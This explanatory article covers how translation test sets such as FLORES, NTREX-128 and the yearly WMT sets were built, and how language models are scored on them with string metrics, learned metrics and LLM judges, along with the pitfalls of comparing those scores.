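# Translation test sets as tests of language models, and the choice between COMET, chrF and spBLEU

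## What a translation score measures

Machine translation evaluation is the study of how well computer systems translate and how to express that as a number. Its basic tool is the test set, a fixed collection of texts in one language that usually comes with human translations into another. Researchers built these sets for systems that only translate, such as Google Translate. Developers of general language models, the kind behind chatbots, now report scores on the same sets as evidence of how well a model handles languages other than English. They use sets such as FLORES-200, NTREX-128 and those from WMT, a yearly conference.

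Each item in a test set has a source, which is the text to be translated, and a reference, which is a translation that the test set's makers supply for comparison. The translation produced by the system under test is the output. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from English to German. The source is "I've entered the burrata dimension", and the output is *ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben*, which uses the verb for putting something in, such as a password. A reference might read *ich bin in die Burrata-Dimension eingetreten*. Three of the output's five words match this reference, and a German reader can roughly guess the meaning despite the wrong verb. The annotator gave the output 70 out of 100.

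Once translators have been paid to write reference translations, a program can compare any number of outputs with them at almost no cost, whereas human raters have to start again with every new system. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, timed professional translators as they rated English–Japanese translations. In the main experiment, each translated passage took them between 54 and 78 seconds on average, depending on how many translations shared the screen. At that rate, rating ten systems on 97 passages once takes 14 to 21 hours for one language pair. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, ran three automatic metrics over about 80,000 translated documents in one project.

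A reference is only one correct translation. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) point out in *Experts, Errors, and Context* that most sources have many correct translations and that nobody has written them all down. This limits how accurate any automatic comparison can be. References are also no longer always written by people. In its 2026 test data, WMT (2026) distinguishes between human translations, machine output that a person has corrected, and pseudo-references, which are machine translations that an automatic procedure has selected and sometimes repaired. Kanojia and colleagues built pseudo-references for ten language pairs that had no human reference.

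### The kinds of scorer

A string metric counts the pieces of text that a model's output shares with the reference translation. BLEU counts words, spBLEU counts subword pieces, and chrF counts short runs of characters. These metrics don't measure meaning, so a good synonym gets little or no credit if the reference uses a different word.

A learned metric is a neural network that predicts how people would rate a new translation. It is trained on past translations and the ratings people gave them. The two most common families are COMET and MetricX. COMET-22, the version most papers mean by "COMET", takes the source, the output and the reference as input.

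A reference-free metric scores a translation using only the source text and the output, so it can be used where nobody has written a reference translation. Researchers also call this quality estimation, and CometKiwi is a common example.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to rate a translation or mark its errors. GEMBA is an early example. WMT planned to run four general models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, alongside BLEU and chrF in its 2026 comparison of metrics.

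Human annotators read the source and the output and judge the translation according to a fixed protocol. Researchers treat these judgments as the standard for automatic metrics, and call testing a metric against them meta-evaluation.

Translation metrics do not use a common scale. MetricX-24 runs from 0 to 25 and lower is better, while CometKiwi runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better. The final selection of translations in Kanojia and colleagues' project averaged 4.005 on MetricX-24 and 0.654 on CometKiwi, but those two scores cannot be compared directly. Two metrics can instead be compared by how they rank the same translations or systems.

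### WMT

Most of the evidence about which metrics to trust comes from WMT, which began in 2006 as the Workshop on Machine Translation and kept its initials when it became a conference ten years later. WMT mainly runs shared tasks, which are competitions in which the organisers release the same new sources to every team, teams submit their systems' outputs by a deadline, and the organisers evaluate all the outputs in the same way.

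The largest of these relevant here is the General Machine Translation task. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 task covered 30 language pairs and 60 systems. Participants submitted 36 of the systems, and the organisers collected the other 24 from language models and online translation services, so a chatbot's model and a dedicated translation system translated the same texts. People rated the outputs for half of the language pairs, and the rest got only automatic scores. The organisers then published the sources, references, outputs and human ratings.

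A separate shared task evaluates the metrics. Teams submit programs that score the outputs from the General task, and the organisers check how closely those scores follow the human ratings. Under the WMT (2026) rules, metrics compete together whether or not they use a reference.

Developers also use the published ratings to train metrics. WMT's archive for metric developers holds rankings from 2008 to 2015 and numerical ratings or error annotations for every year since. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, for instance, made their learned metric by further training Gemma 3, an openly available language model from Google, on public WMT data. WMT therefore supplies both the ratings used to train learned metrics and, in later years, the ratings used to test them. This testing does not establish how well the metrics work on text unlike WMT's. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues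 raised this concern in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* and collected 18,800 human annotations on news and two technical subjects to investigate it.

### How people rate a translation

Learned metrics imitate human ratings, so what they measure depends on how those ratings were collected. WMT's organisers have changed the rating procedure several times. In 2006 and 2007, annotators gave separate marks for adequacy (whether the output keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads well). Then, until 2016, they ranked competing outputs.

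Direct assessment (DA) replaced ranking in 2017. The annotator gives each translation a single score from 0 to 100, without having to say what is wrong with it. This is fast and needs no specialist training, but the scores are noisy. Freitag and colleagues found a worse problem when they had professionals re-evaluate ten sets of English–German translations from WMT 2020, three of them by human translators. WMT's own ratings, from a pool of researchers and translators, had ranked one of the human translations last. The professionals, who marked individual errors, ranked the three human translations highest. These problems are relevant to COMET-22 because the "da" in its full name, wmt22-comet-da, stands for direct assessment.

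The professionals were using Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, in which the annotator highlights every error, assigns it to a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology and so on) and grades its severity. The score is the sum of the penalties for these errors, so the annotator gives no overall rating. In Freitag and colleagues' version, a minor error adds 1 point, a major error 5 and a small punctuation error 0.1, though a missing comma in "Let's eat, grandma" counts as major because it changes the meaning. A passage too garbled for anyone to identify individual errors adds 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between separating the systems and keeping their order stable when the sample changed.

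MQM's drawback is the price. It needs trained experts, who are hard to find for many languages, and Kocmi and colleagues put the cost of a rated passage at up to ten times that of direct assessment. There is an oddity in the arithmetic too. A text with two major errors scores −10 in their notation. Repeat the text and its translation, and the score falls to −20, though the translation is no worse than before. (Freitag and colleagues contained this by counting at most five errors per passage.)

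Error Span Annotation, or ESA, is Kocmi and colleagues' compromise. Annotators highlight errors and mark them as minor or major, but don't categorize them. They then give an overall score from 0 to 100 with their highlights in view. The burrata sentence above lost its 30 points this way. Another source sentence in the same study, "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted", was translated into German with "lard" in place of "chard", and the translation scored 17. To test the method, the researchers had annotators re-rate 13 English–German translations from WMT 2023, twice with ESA, using different annotators each time, and once with MQM. They then compared the results with the original MQM ratings. ESA and the repeated MQM did equally well, matching the original on which of two systems was better in 74 of the 78 possible pairings, although the ESA annotators were bilingual speakers and translators,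 not MQM experts. The test covered only one language pair and a fairly small sample, but the result was good enough that WMT used ESA in 2025 for all but two of the language pairs that people rated.

For 2026 WMT moved to contrastive ESA. Annotators still mark errors and give a score from 0 to 100, but they now see several translations of the same source side by side. The scale has steps of five points, with a description for each band. A score of 85 or above means the text needs little or no proofreading, and 20 or below means someone should translate it again from scratch. Zouhar and colleagues tried one, two, three and four translations per screen. Three worked best, and WMT adopted that layout. Time per passage fell from 77.8 seconds to 53.7, and the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. A mediocre translation scores about half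 a point lower on average when shown next to an excellent one. This is less than most of the differences between systems, and shuffling which translations appear together spreads the effect across them.

### Segments and systems

A segment is the unit of text that receives a score. Segments used to be sentences, but in WMT's 2025 test sets each was one or more paragraphs, typically around a hundred words. Segment-level evaluation measures how good the translation of a particular passage is. System-level evaluation compares how well systems translate overall, usually by averaging each system's scores over all the segments in the test set. Almost every published figure of the form "model A scores X on FLORES" is system-level.

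A scorer can be poor at the segment level and still useful at the system level, as human annotators show. In Zouhar and colleagues' three-translation setting, two annotators scoring the same passage differed by 17 points on average. That is nearly the distance between the best and worst of the ten systems, whose averages ran from 83.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, down to 64.5. One paragraph is therefore not enough to rank the systems. Yet when the researchers recomputed the ranking from random portions of the data, it mostly resembled the full one, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 (1 would mean an identical order). Over many passages, one annotator's harshness and another's leniency tend to cancel.

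But averaging cancels only errors that point in different directions. If a metric gives one system's style of translation a few extra points on every passage, a test set ten times as long will only make the same wrong result look more certain. Something similar happened at WMT in 2025. The organisers first released an automatic ranking, and warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that it might favour systems that generate several candidate translations and use a metric to choose among them. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a participant's system, came first in that ranking for all but one language pair, but was considerably below the best systems in the later human ratings. For 2026, WMT (2026) decided to publish no preliminary automatic ranking and to have people evaluate every submitted system except obviously broken ones.

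A company announcing a language model, or a research group comparing two of them in fifty languages, will normally run a public test set through one or two automatic metrics and report the averages. If one system wins on chrF and the other on COMET-22, both scores can be correct, because chrF measures how much text the output shares with a reference translation, while COMET-22 uses a neural network to predict how people would rate it. These scores alone don't establish which system translates better. The answer may depend on the language, the kinds of systems being compared, and whether either system used a metric to choose its translations.

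## How FLORES, NTREX and the WMT test sets were built

FLORES and NTREX each consist of a single collection of English text with human translations into a hundred or more languages. WMT covers far fewer language pairs, and its organisers gather new texts every year because a competition needs texts that no participant has seen.

### FLORES

Researchers at Facebook AI Research released FLORES-101 in 2021, mainly for low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training a translation system. Goyal, Gao and colleagues found in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* that most existing test sets covered few such languages. The test sets that included more of them often covered a single subject, such as COVID-19 or religion, or relied on error-prone automatic methods.

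The 3,001 sentences in FLORES-101 come from three English-language sites run by the organisation behind Wikipedia. A third are from Wikinews, a third from Wikijunior (nonfiction for children up to 12) and a third from the travel guide Wikivoyage. The researchers picked articles at random and took three to five consecutive sentences from the beginning, middle or end of each. They started from English because many low-resource languages have few well-written Wikipedia articles, and because hardly anyone is qualified to translate directly between, say, Xhosa and Thai. Every language has the same sentences, so any of the 101 can serve as the source and any other as the reference, which gives 10,100 translation directions.

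The translators were native speakers of the target language with at least two years' experience, and they were not allowed to use machine translation. A second group of translators edited their work, and after some automatic checks a separate company reviewed a fifth of the sentences in each language. Its reviewers marked errors and computed a score out of 100. Any language that scored below 90 went back for retranslation. Even in the languages that passed, an average of 15% of the reviewed sentences still had a major or critical error.

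The researchers divided the sentences into three parts. Anyone can download "dev", 997 sentences for use while building a system, and "devtest", 1,012 sentences for reporting results. The researchers kept the remaining 992 private, and outside systems could be scored on them only through the researchers' own server. A published FLORES score is therefore usually an average over the devtest sentences.

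In 2022 Meta's No Language Left Behind project extended the same sentences to 204 language varieties as FLORES-200. Some languages count twice because they appear in two scripts, as Kashmiri does in Arabic and Devanagari. The Open Language Data Initiative now maintains the public parts as FLORES+ and accepts corrections and new languages from outside. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task of the Open Language Data* (Dale, Burchell et al., 2025) reports eight accepted contributions in one year, seven of which extended or revised existing open datasets such as FLORES+. Two papers that report FLORES+ scores a year apart may therefore have used different references for the same language.

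FLORES keeps a few neighbouring sentences together, but evaluators normally have each one translated and scored separately, so a system may lack information that the human translator had. For example, when the travel-guide sentence "It is closed on Mondays" is translated into German, "it" becomes *er*, *sie* or *es* depending on whether the previous sentence was about a park, a church or a museum. The translator could look that up because FLORES records the web address of every article, but a system given only that sentence has to guess.

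### Sources that are themselves translations

In the English-to-Zulu direction of FLORES, the system translates an original English sentence, such as one from Wikivoyage, and the evaluator compares the output with a translator's Zulu version. In the Zulu-to-English direction, the system translates the translator's Zulu version, and the evaluator uses the original English sentence as the reference.

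This matters because translated text is often more literal than text written freely in the same language and keeps some of the original's structure, which researchers call translationese. A system translating back into English therefore gets Zulu that is already closer to English in structure, which probably makes the task easier than translating ordinary Zulu. Goyal and colleagues knew about the problem. They guessed that it would make little difference for low-resource languages, where systems were still making many severe mistakes, and they thought that being able to test pairs like Xhosa–Zulu at all was worth the risk. That was reasonable in 2021, but the argument gets weaker as systems improve.

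In a pair such as Xhosa–Zulu, both sides were translated from English by people who never saw each other's work. If the Xhosa translator left out a detail, a perfect Zulu translation of the Xhosa will also lack it and so differ from the Zulu reference. If 15% of the sentences in each language contained a serious error, and the errors were independent, about 28% of the sentence pairs would have one on at least one side. The real figure is probably lower, since the same difficult sentences are likely to cause errors in both languages. Related languages have another problem, which Goyal and colleagues illustrate with Spanish and Catalan. A Catalan translation of a Spanish sentence usually stays very close to it, but two separate translations from English can differ more, which makes the languages look less alike than they are.

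Like FLORES, NTREX-128 was translated out of English. Federmann, Kocmi and Xin (2022) had professionals translate the English side of WMT's 2019 news test, which has 1,997 sentences from 123 articles, into 128 languages. They also proposed using human ratings to filter out poor translations. The whole set is public. Because it contains complete articles, it can test document translation, though evaluators commonly score it sentence by sentence, as they do FLORES. Federmann and colleagues compared translation into and out of English and found that the direction affects how useful the metric scores are. They recommend using NTREX-128 only for translation out of English.

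WMT had made a similar change in 2019. Until then, its test set for a language pair usually mixed texts from both languages, so about half of the sources in either direction were translations. Since 2019 the organisers have generally used only texts originally written in the source language. WMT covers fewer pairs than FLORES partly because each new source language now requires its own texts and translations.

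### The yearly WMT sets and WMT24++

For most of its history, WMT's main task used only recent online news articles. In 2022 the organisers added other kinds of text and renamed the task the General Machine Translation task. By 2024 the English sources came from four kinds of text, which WMT calls domains: news, fiction, social media and transcribed speech.

The 2024 WMT set had references in only nine languages for its English texts. *WMT24++* (Deutsch, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) extended it with commissioned translations into 46 more languages and dialects, for a total of 55. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of WMT24++ as 171 documents in 998 segments, most of them paragraphs. WMT24++ is therefore a compromise between FLORES's wide language coverage and WMT's longer, more varied texts. All its source texts were originally written in English,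 so translating into English raises the same problem as with FLORES.

WMT24++ also differs from FLORES and NTREX in including two versions of most references, the original translation and another person's correction of it. Deutsch and colleagues recommend the corrected version as the default. A second reference gives a metric more of the possible wordings to compare against, but a corrected translation adds fewer than an independent one would, because it keeps most of the first translator's wording.

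### WMT25: recent and difficult texts

A random sample of text contains many sentences that every good system translates correctly, which don't help to distinguish one system from another. *TACTICS* (Bathala, Shrimal et al., 2026) makes this criticism of both families of test sets. WMT's contents depend on which domains the organisers choose, and those of FLORES depend on what its source websites contain, so neither is guaranteed to include the things on which systems differ. WMT has partly dealt with this through "test suites", extra collections that outside researchers contribute to test particular problems such as grammatical gender. The organisers also made the main test set harder for 2025.

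According to the WMT25 findings by Kocmi and colleagues, the organizers started with recent texts to reduce the chance that a system had seen them in training. The English news texts were opinion pieces from February 2025, which they preferred to ordinary reporting because the style is more complex. The social media texts were conversations posted on Mastodon in March and April. The fiction was the first two chapters of an amateur story published that April on Archive of Our Own, a fan-fiction site. For speech, they used automatically transcribed YouTube clips of 30 to 50 seconds. The Japanese fiction was an exception. Its two stories date from 1938 and 1942, although a digital library had only just added them. Czech sources had no fiction but included school exercises and, for translation into German, dialogues with a booking assistant. Most language pairs had four domains and a few had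 five.

Each domain contains about 9,000 words, generally in 60 to 100 segments. The organisers aimed for similar numbers of segments in each domain so that no domain would dominate the overall average. The table gives the figures for English sources.

| Domain | Documents | Segments | Words per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 14 | 94 | 95 |
| Fiction | 2 | 85 | 117 |
| Speech | 62 | 62 | 145 |
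| Social media | 9 | 91 | 98 |

Together these come to 332 segments and nearly 37,000 words. FLORES devtest has three times as many items but only about 21,000 words, because its sentences average 21 words each. But WMT25 has much less variety in some domains. For example, its English fiction score depends entirely on one story by one author.

The organisers then used difficulty sampling to choose among the texts they had collected. They used sentinel-src-25, a model that takes only the source text as input and predicts how well it will be translated. The model is a modified version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual neural network, trained on sources paired with ratings of their translations. Its predictions therefore rely on features of the source that tended to go with low ratings in the training data. The organisers scored every paragraph, averaged the scores for each document and kept the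 documents with the worst predicted quality. Finally, they read through the selection and removed garbled texts, which such a model can easily score as difficult.

For speech, the organisers started with about 2,700 clips per language, discarded 90% after sampling and then kept roughly a third of the rest by hand. They used difficulty sampling only for news, speech and social media because they had too few texts in the other domains. They found that speech was the hardest domain and fiction the easiest. The organisers suggest errors in the automatic transcripts as a cause, but difficulty sampling may also have contributed, since it was applied to speech and not to fiction. It also makes scores harder to compare across years, since a system's score can fall simply because the texts are harder.

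Professional agencies translated the WMT25 texts. A different partner paid for each language pair, so the agencies varied, and the quality of the references may vary too. In the Czech speech data, the translators watched the videos and corrected the transcripts before translating. Systems received the uncorrected transcripts, though they could also use the video. A system that used only the transcript could therefore translate a misheard word faithfully and still not match the reference.

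Participants received whole documents, divided into paragraphs but not sentences, and could choose how to split them. The organisers asked the general language models to translate each document in one go. If a model lost the paragraph breaks, they gave it the paragraphs one at a time. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the data as whole documents, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, translated only 27% that way. So the weaker models translated much of the test with less context than the stronger ones.

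### WMT26: instructions, video and missing references

The 2026 set covers 23 language pairs, 19 of them from English. Three are from Czech, into German, Ukrainian and Vietnamese, and one is from Chinese into Japanese. Eleven pairs are new, including English into Thai, Kazakh and Armenian, and into the small European languages Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi.

Every document in WMT26 now comes with instructions for translating it, and WMT counts a failure to follow them as a translation error. *ESTS at WMT26* (2026), a paper on one team's entry in a related task, summarises the instructions. News needs a formal journalistic style, while social media posts should stay informal and keep user names, links and hashtags intact. Some documents contain HTML, the code behind web pages, or JSON, a format for storing data, and the system must translate the text without breaking the code. WMT26 therefore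 also tests whether a system can follow instructions. A service that accepts only a text and a target language cannot act on a request for a particular tone.

Across 16 of the 23 language pairs, Kanojia and colleagues counted 198 documents for each pair from English, 315 for Czech to German and 190 for Chinese to Japanese. Of the documents in those 16 pairs, 64% are transcripts of speech and 22% are social media conversations. The rest are news, software text, school material and fact-checking articles. Speech makes up a smaller share of the text than of the documents, because spoken documents are short. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues weight each document by its number of segments, which brings every domain they used to about 180 segments.

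More than four-fifths of the documents in those 16 pairs come with a video or a screenshot. WMT introduced screenshots of social media conversations in 2025, partly because translators had asked for them. The layout of a conversation can show who is replying to whom. In 2026 the human raters judge spoken texts against the original video. Participants may still work from the automatic transcript alone, but they then risk losing points for its mistakes. The evaluation task gives text-only metrics a corrected transcript as the source, so they may penalise a system for an error that was already in the system's input.

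The way references are made also changed. FLORES's translators had to work without machine translation, whereas WMT encouraged its 2026 translators to start from machine output and correct it. Kanojia and colleagues made pseudo-references for the ten pairs without a human reference, and also for six pairs that have human or human-corrected references, so that the two kinds can be compared. The metric developers received no reference for Czech to Ukrainian. So for much of WMT26, COMET-22, chrF and spBLEU compare one machine's output with another's.

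The main sets differ in size and design as follows.

| Test set | Original texts | Size | Coverage | References |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-101 (2021) | English Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage | 3,001 sentences, 2,009 public | 101 languages | One human translation |
| FLORES-200 (2022), now FLORES+ | Same sentences | Same; FLORES+ has the public parts | 204 varieties at release, more since | One human translation |
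| NTREX-128 (2022) | English news from WMT19 | 1,997 sentences, all public | 128 languages | One human translation |
| WMT24++ (2025) | English news, fiction, social media and speech from WMT24 | 998 segments, all public | 55 languages and dialects | Human translation, usually with a corrected version |
| WMT25 | New texts in English, Czech and Japanese | About 9,000 words per domain, public after the competition | 30 language pairs | Usually one human translation; none for some pairs |
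| WMT26 | New texts in English, Czech and Chinese | 198 documents for most pairs from English | 23 language pairs | Human, machine output corrected by a person, or pseudo-reference |

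## How language models came to be scored on translation test sets

In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3, a language model it had not trained specifically to translate, on WMT news texts from 2014 and 2016. Its researchers put example translations in the prompt, followed by a new sentence, and calculated BLEU on the text the model produced next. In this method, called few-shot prompting, the model picks up the task from the examples, and its parameters don't change. The test sets paired English with French, German and Romanian, and dedicated translation systems already had years of published BLEU scores on them, so OpenAI could compare GPT-3 with those systems. Google tested PaLM on the same three language pairs, among others, in 2022. BLOOM, an open multilingual model from the same year, was also tested on FLORES-101.

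Developers could use the test sets for free and without hiring raters. With FLORES, they could test two hundred languages using one prompt template and one evaluation script. The alternatives were often poor. In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) complain that some leading developers report multilingual ability only through translated versions of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions written in English. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) call FLORES-200 the de facto standard for evaluating translation.

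### ChatGPT and GPT-4 on FLORES

In *ChatGPT MT*, the first broad test of a chatbot on translation, Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT translate the FLORES-200 devtest sentences from English into 203 other language varieties. They left out translation into English because the original English sentences were probably in the training data of OpenAI's models. They compared ChatGPT with the published results of NLLB, the translation model Meta built alongside FLORES-200, and with Google Translate, which they ran on the 115 languages it supported. GPT-4 cost twenty times as much as ChatGPT, so they tested it on only 20 languages, including some where ChatGPT did well against NLLB and some where it did badly.

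Robinson and colleagues compared ChatGPT with NLLB in 201 languages. NLLB had the higher chrF++ score in 169 of them, and its average lead over all 201 was 11.9 points. The gap depended heavily on how much text a language has. Given five examples in the prompt, ChatGPT beat NLLB in 47% of the high-resource languages and 6% of the low-resource ones. GPT-4 improved on ChatGPT mainly where ChatGPT had been weak. The score rose from 71.3 to 71.7 in French and from 6.7 to 24.1 in Swati, where NLLB scored 43.3. Robinson and colleagues used only string metrics, because COMET does not support many of the low-resource languages they wanted to cover.

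Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, compared eight models on FLORES-101. They covered 102 languages, each translated to and from English, French and Chinese, 606 directions in all. To save money, they used only the first 100 sentences in each direction. GPT-4 had a higher spBLEU score than NLLB in 40.91% of the directions involving English. This figure is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's 16% in Robinson and colleagues' study, because Zhu and colleagues tested a stronger model, both into and out of English, against a small version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters.

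They also reported COMET-22 scores, and the two metrics give conflicting results for some of the systems. The table gives the average scores for translation from English into eight Germanic and eight Romance languages. M2M-100 is an older translation model from Meta.

| System | Germanic, spBLEU | Germanic, COMET-22 | Romance, spBLEU | Romance, COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36.3 | 87.8 | 41.4 | 89.0 |
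| M2M-100 | 37.3 | 86.5 | 43.0 | 87.6 |
| NLLB | 38.5 | 87.3 | 43.5 | 88.1 |

In both groups ChatGPT comes last of the three on spBLEU and first on COMET-22. GPT-4 and NLLB also swap places between the two metrics for translation into Slavic languages. The 40.91% figure is based on wins on spBLEU, so it could have been quite different on COMET-22.

Zhu and colleagues withheld the FLORES results of one of their eight models, BLOOMZ, because its training data included FLORES-200. To see whether this mattered, they had experts translate 1,000 English news sentences from late 2023 into Chinese. BLOOMZ did much worse on these than on FLORES, while each of the other models did about equally well on both.

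### Running a model on a test set

Unlike a dedicated translation system, a general model needs a prompt, and there is no standard one. In 2025 Tencent's researchers used one sentence asking for a translation "without additional explanation", and wrote it in Chinese when Chinese was one of the two languages. Alastruey and colleagues added a reminder that the reply must be a translation, not the original text. Kocmi and colleagues wrote longer instructions for WMT's Multilingual Instruction task, which tested 20 language models on translation and other work. They based these instructions on what human translators are told and wrote a version for each domain.

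The evaluator then decides whether to include examples. Zhu and colleagues gave eight sentence pairs and no instruction, and found that once a prompt contained examples, even an unreasonable instruction did little harm. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) also used eight examples when testing Google's Gemma models on WMT24++. In Robinson and colleagues' study, five examples raised ChatGPT's chrF++ by only 0.88 points on average. Examples can also raise a score without improving the translation. Without examples, ChatGPT could not write Santali in its own script, Ol Chiki, and scored 0.3. With five examples, it copied characters from the prompt into meaningless text and scored 13.8.

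Evaluators also choose different sampling settings. Temperature controls how much randomness there is in the choice of each word. Robinson and colleagues set it to 0.3, while Kocmi and colleagues set it to 0 for the Multilingual Instruction task, so that a model nearly always picks the most likely next word. Many newer models can also reason at length before they answer, and evaluators differ in how much reasoning they allow. Alastruey and colleagues ran GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, at low reasoning effort because it otherwise sometimes got stuck in endless loops. In *North Small Translate*, Cohere's report on its translation model, Kocmi and colleagues kept reasoning on for every model that offered it. Results listed under "GPT-OSS 120B" in two tables can therefore come from rather different set-ups.

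A model's reply may contain more than the translation. Suppose it reproduces a 20-word reference exactly but begins with "Sure! Here is the German translation", six words that match nothing in the reference. BLEU measures how many of the reply's one- to four-word sequences also appear in the reference, so the extra words lower the score from 100 to about 75. A model that would have scored 40 would lose the same proportion and get about 30 if it started every reply this way. This 10-point loss is more than twice the gap between ChatGPT and GPT-4 in Zhu and colleagues' results for English into Germanic languages. Researchers can remove such openings with a script or prompt the model to put the translation between two markers, but a badly written extraction rule may also delete part of the translation.

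Evaluators must also decide how to score refusals and empty replies. String metrics give a refusal almost nothing because it shares hardly any text with the reference, but COMET-22 is more lenient with useless output. When Zhu and colleagues had OPT-175B, an early open model, translate from English into four Dravidian languages, it averaged 0.02 on spBLEU and 32.5 on COMET-22. A model that refuses 20 of 1,000 sentences and averages 85 on COMET-22 for the rest has an overall average of 85 if the evaluator drops the refusals, 83.9 if each gets a score of 32, and 83.3 if each counts as zero. The choice changes the average by up to 1.7 points, which is more than GPT-4's 1.2-point lead over NLLB when translating into Germanic languages. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent, counts empty outputs as zero on its translation test sets but averages only the valid replies on a separate test of instruction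 following.

Some replies are fluent translations into the wrong language. String metrics penalise these heavily, but a learned metric may not. Alastruey and colleagues saw this problem in every model they tested, so they ran a language identification program on the outputs and used its results to adjust the learned metrics' scores, but not chrF++. String metrics can also score a translation too low when it is in the right language but the wrong script. On Serbian in Cyrillic, ChatGPT scored 3.3 on chrF++ and NLLB scored 59.7. ChatGPT probably wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet, which many Serbian readers would accept but which shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference.

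### Test sets and metrics in current reports

Tencent has published two reports, 14 months apart, that use FLORES-200 with the same number of languages and directions (33 and 1,056) but have no metric in common. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) uses CometKiwi and xCOMET-XXL, a large successor to COMET-22. The team had already used CometKiwi to filter the model's training data and xCOMET-XXL as one of the rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs and is adjusted towards those that score well. The training data also included the FLORES-200 development sentences, though these are separate from the devtest sentences.

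In the November 2026 report the team replaced both metrics with two scores from LLM judges. TransRubric averages ratings by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model, and GEMBA uses GPT-OSS 120B as the judge. The team argues that strong models now get such similar results on standard test sets that neural metrics are poor at distinguishing them or showing where they go wrong. This may well be right, but the record of earlier scores was one of the original attractions of these test sets, and readers cannot use the 2025 figures to see how far the 2026 models have come. Tencent partly makes up for this by scoring its previous model again. The change also raises the question of whether a judge favours its own translations, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning on, has the highest TransRubric average in the report, while Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on GEMBA.

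Other developers have made different choices. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues, 2026) uses MetricX to compare Google's translation models with the Gemma 3 models they are based on. The table lists the main combinations of test set and metric. BOUQuET is a test set that Meta wrote from scratch and extended to 275 languages, and BLASER 3 is Meta's reference-free metric.

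| Source | Models | Test set | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* | Tencent's Hunyuan-MT | FLORES-200, WMT24++ | xCOMET-XXL, CometKiwi |
| Finkelstein and colleagues | Google's TranslateGemma and Gemma 3 | WMT24++ | MetricX |
| *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* | Gemma series | WMT24++ | xCOMET, CometKiwi |
| Alastruey and colleagues | Meta's Omnilingual MT | FLORES+ | chrF++ |
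| Alastruey and colleagues | Meta's Omnilingual MT | BOUQuET, Bible | chrF++; BLASER 3, MetricX and xCOMET, adjusted for wrong-language output |
| Kocmi and colleagues | Cohere's North Small Translate | WMT26 | GPT-5.6 Sol as LLM judge, without references |
| Kocmi and colleagues | Cohere's North Small Translate | WMT24++ | xCOMET-XL |
| *Hy-MT3* | Tencent's Hy-MT3 | FLORES-200, WMT26 | TransRubric and GEMBA (LLM judges) |

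Google, Meta and Tencent each use a metric they developed themselves. This is convenient, and the metrics may be good, but scores can be biased when the metric and the model share components. Alastruey and colleagues saw this risk with BLASER 3, which uses the same encoder (the component that turns text into numbers) as one of their translation models. So they used MetricX to estimate how many languages their models understand well enough.

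A system can do poorly in one report and well in another, even when both use the same test set and the same family of metrics. On WMT24++, Tencent's 2025 report gives Google Translate 0.58 on xCOMET-XXL, well below the 0.65 it gives Qwen3-8B, a small general model. A year later, Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere gave Google Translate 80.8 out of 100 on the smaller xCOMET-XL, the third-best result in their table. The two teams used different sets of languages and different versions of the metric, and Google may have improved its service in between. The published figures do not show how much each of these contributed.

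Cohere's table contains a second reversal on WMT26, a test set the researchers chose because its texts came out after they had finished building their model. Google Translate scored 68.2 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, placing fourteenth out of 16 systems. Both the metric and the test set changed, so the drop could come from the judge, the harder texts, or WMT26's translation instructions.

### Translation scores and general multilingual ability

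Developers of general models usually report translation scores to show that a model works in many languages, and some evidence supports this use. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) compares translation quality with results on other multilingual tests, for models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The median correlation was 0.92 for AfriMMLU (exam questions in African languages), 0.87 for HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text) and 0.83 for Belebele (reading comprehension). All three tests are multiple-choice, so a model can do well on them without writing a sentence in the language. Part of the correlation probably comes from the amount of training text in each language, since a model trained on a lot of Swahili should be better both at translating it and at answering questions in it.

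The Multilingual Instruction task is a harder comparison because it includes free writing. Human raters judged answers to 46 open-ended questions in ten languages for naturalness, coherence and how well they followed instructions. Sixteen of the 20 models have both these ratings and an automatic translation ranking, and the two orders are almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). The models range from Mistral 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of this agreement comes from large models being better than small ones at most things.

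The other four models were two from TowerPlus, a family tuned for translation, and two from EuroLLM, a multilingual family. They failed so often on the open-ended questions that the organisers left them out of the human rating. In translation, TowerPlus 9B still ranked above Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size, but it scored lower on linguistic puzzles, with 8.5 points out of 100 to Llama's 10.8. A good translation score is therefore much weaker evidence of general ability if the developer has trained the model specifically to translate.

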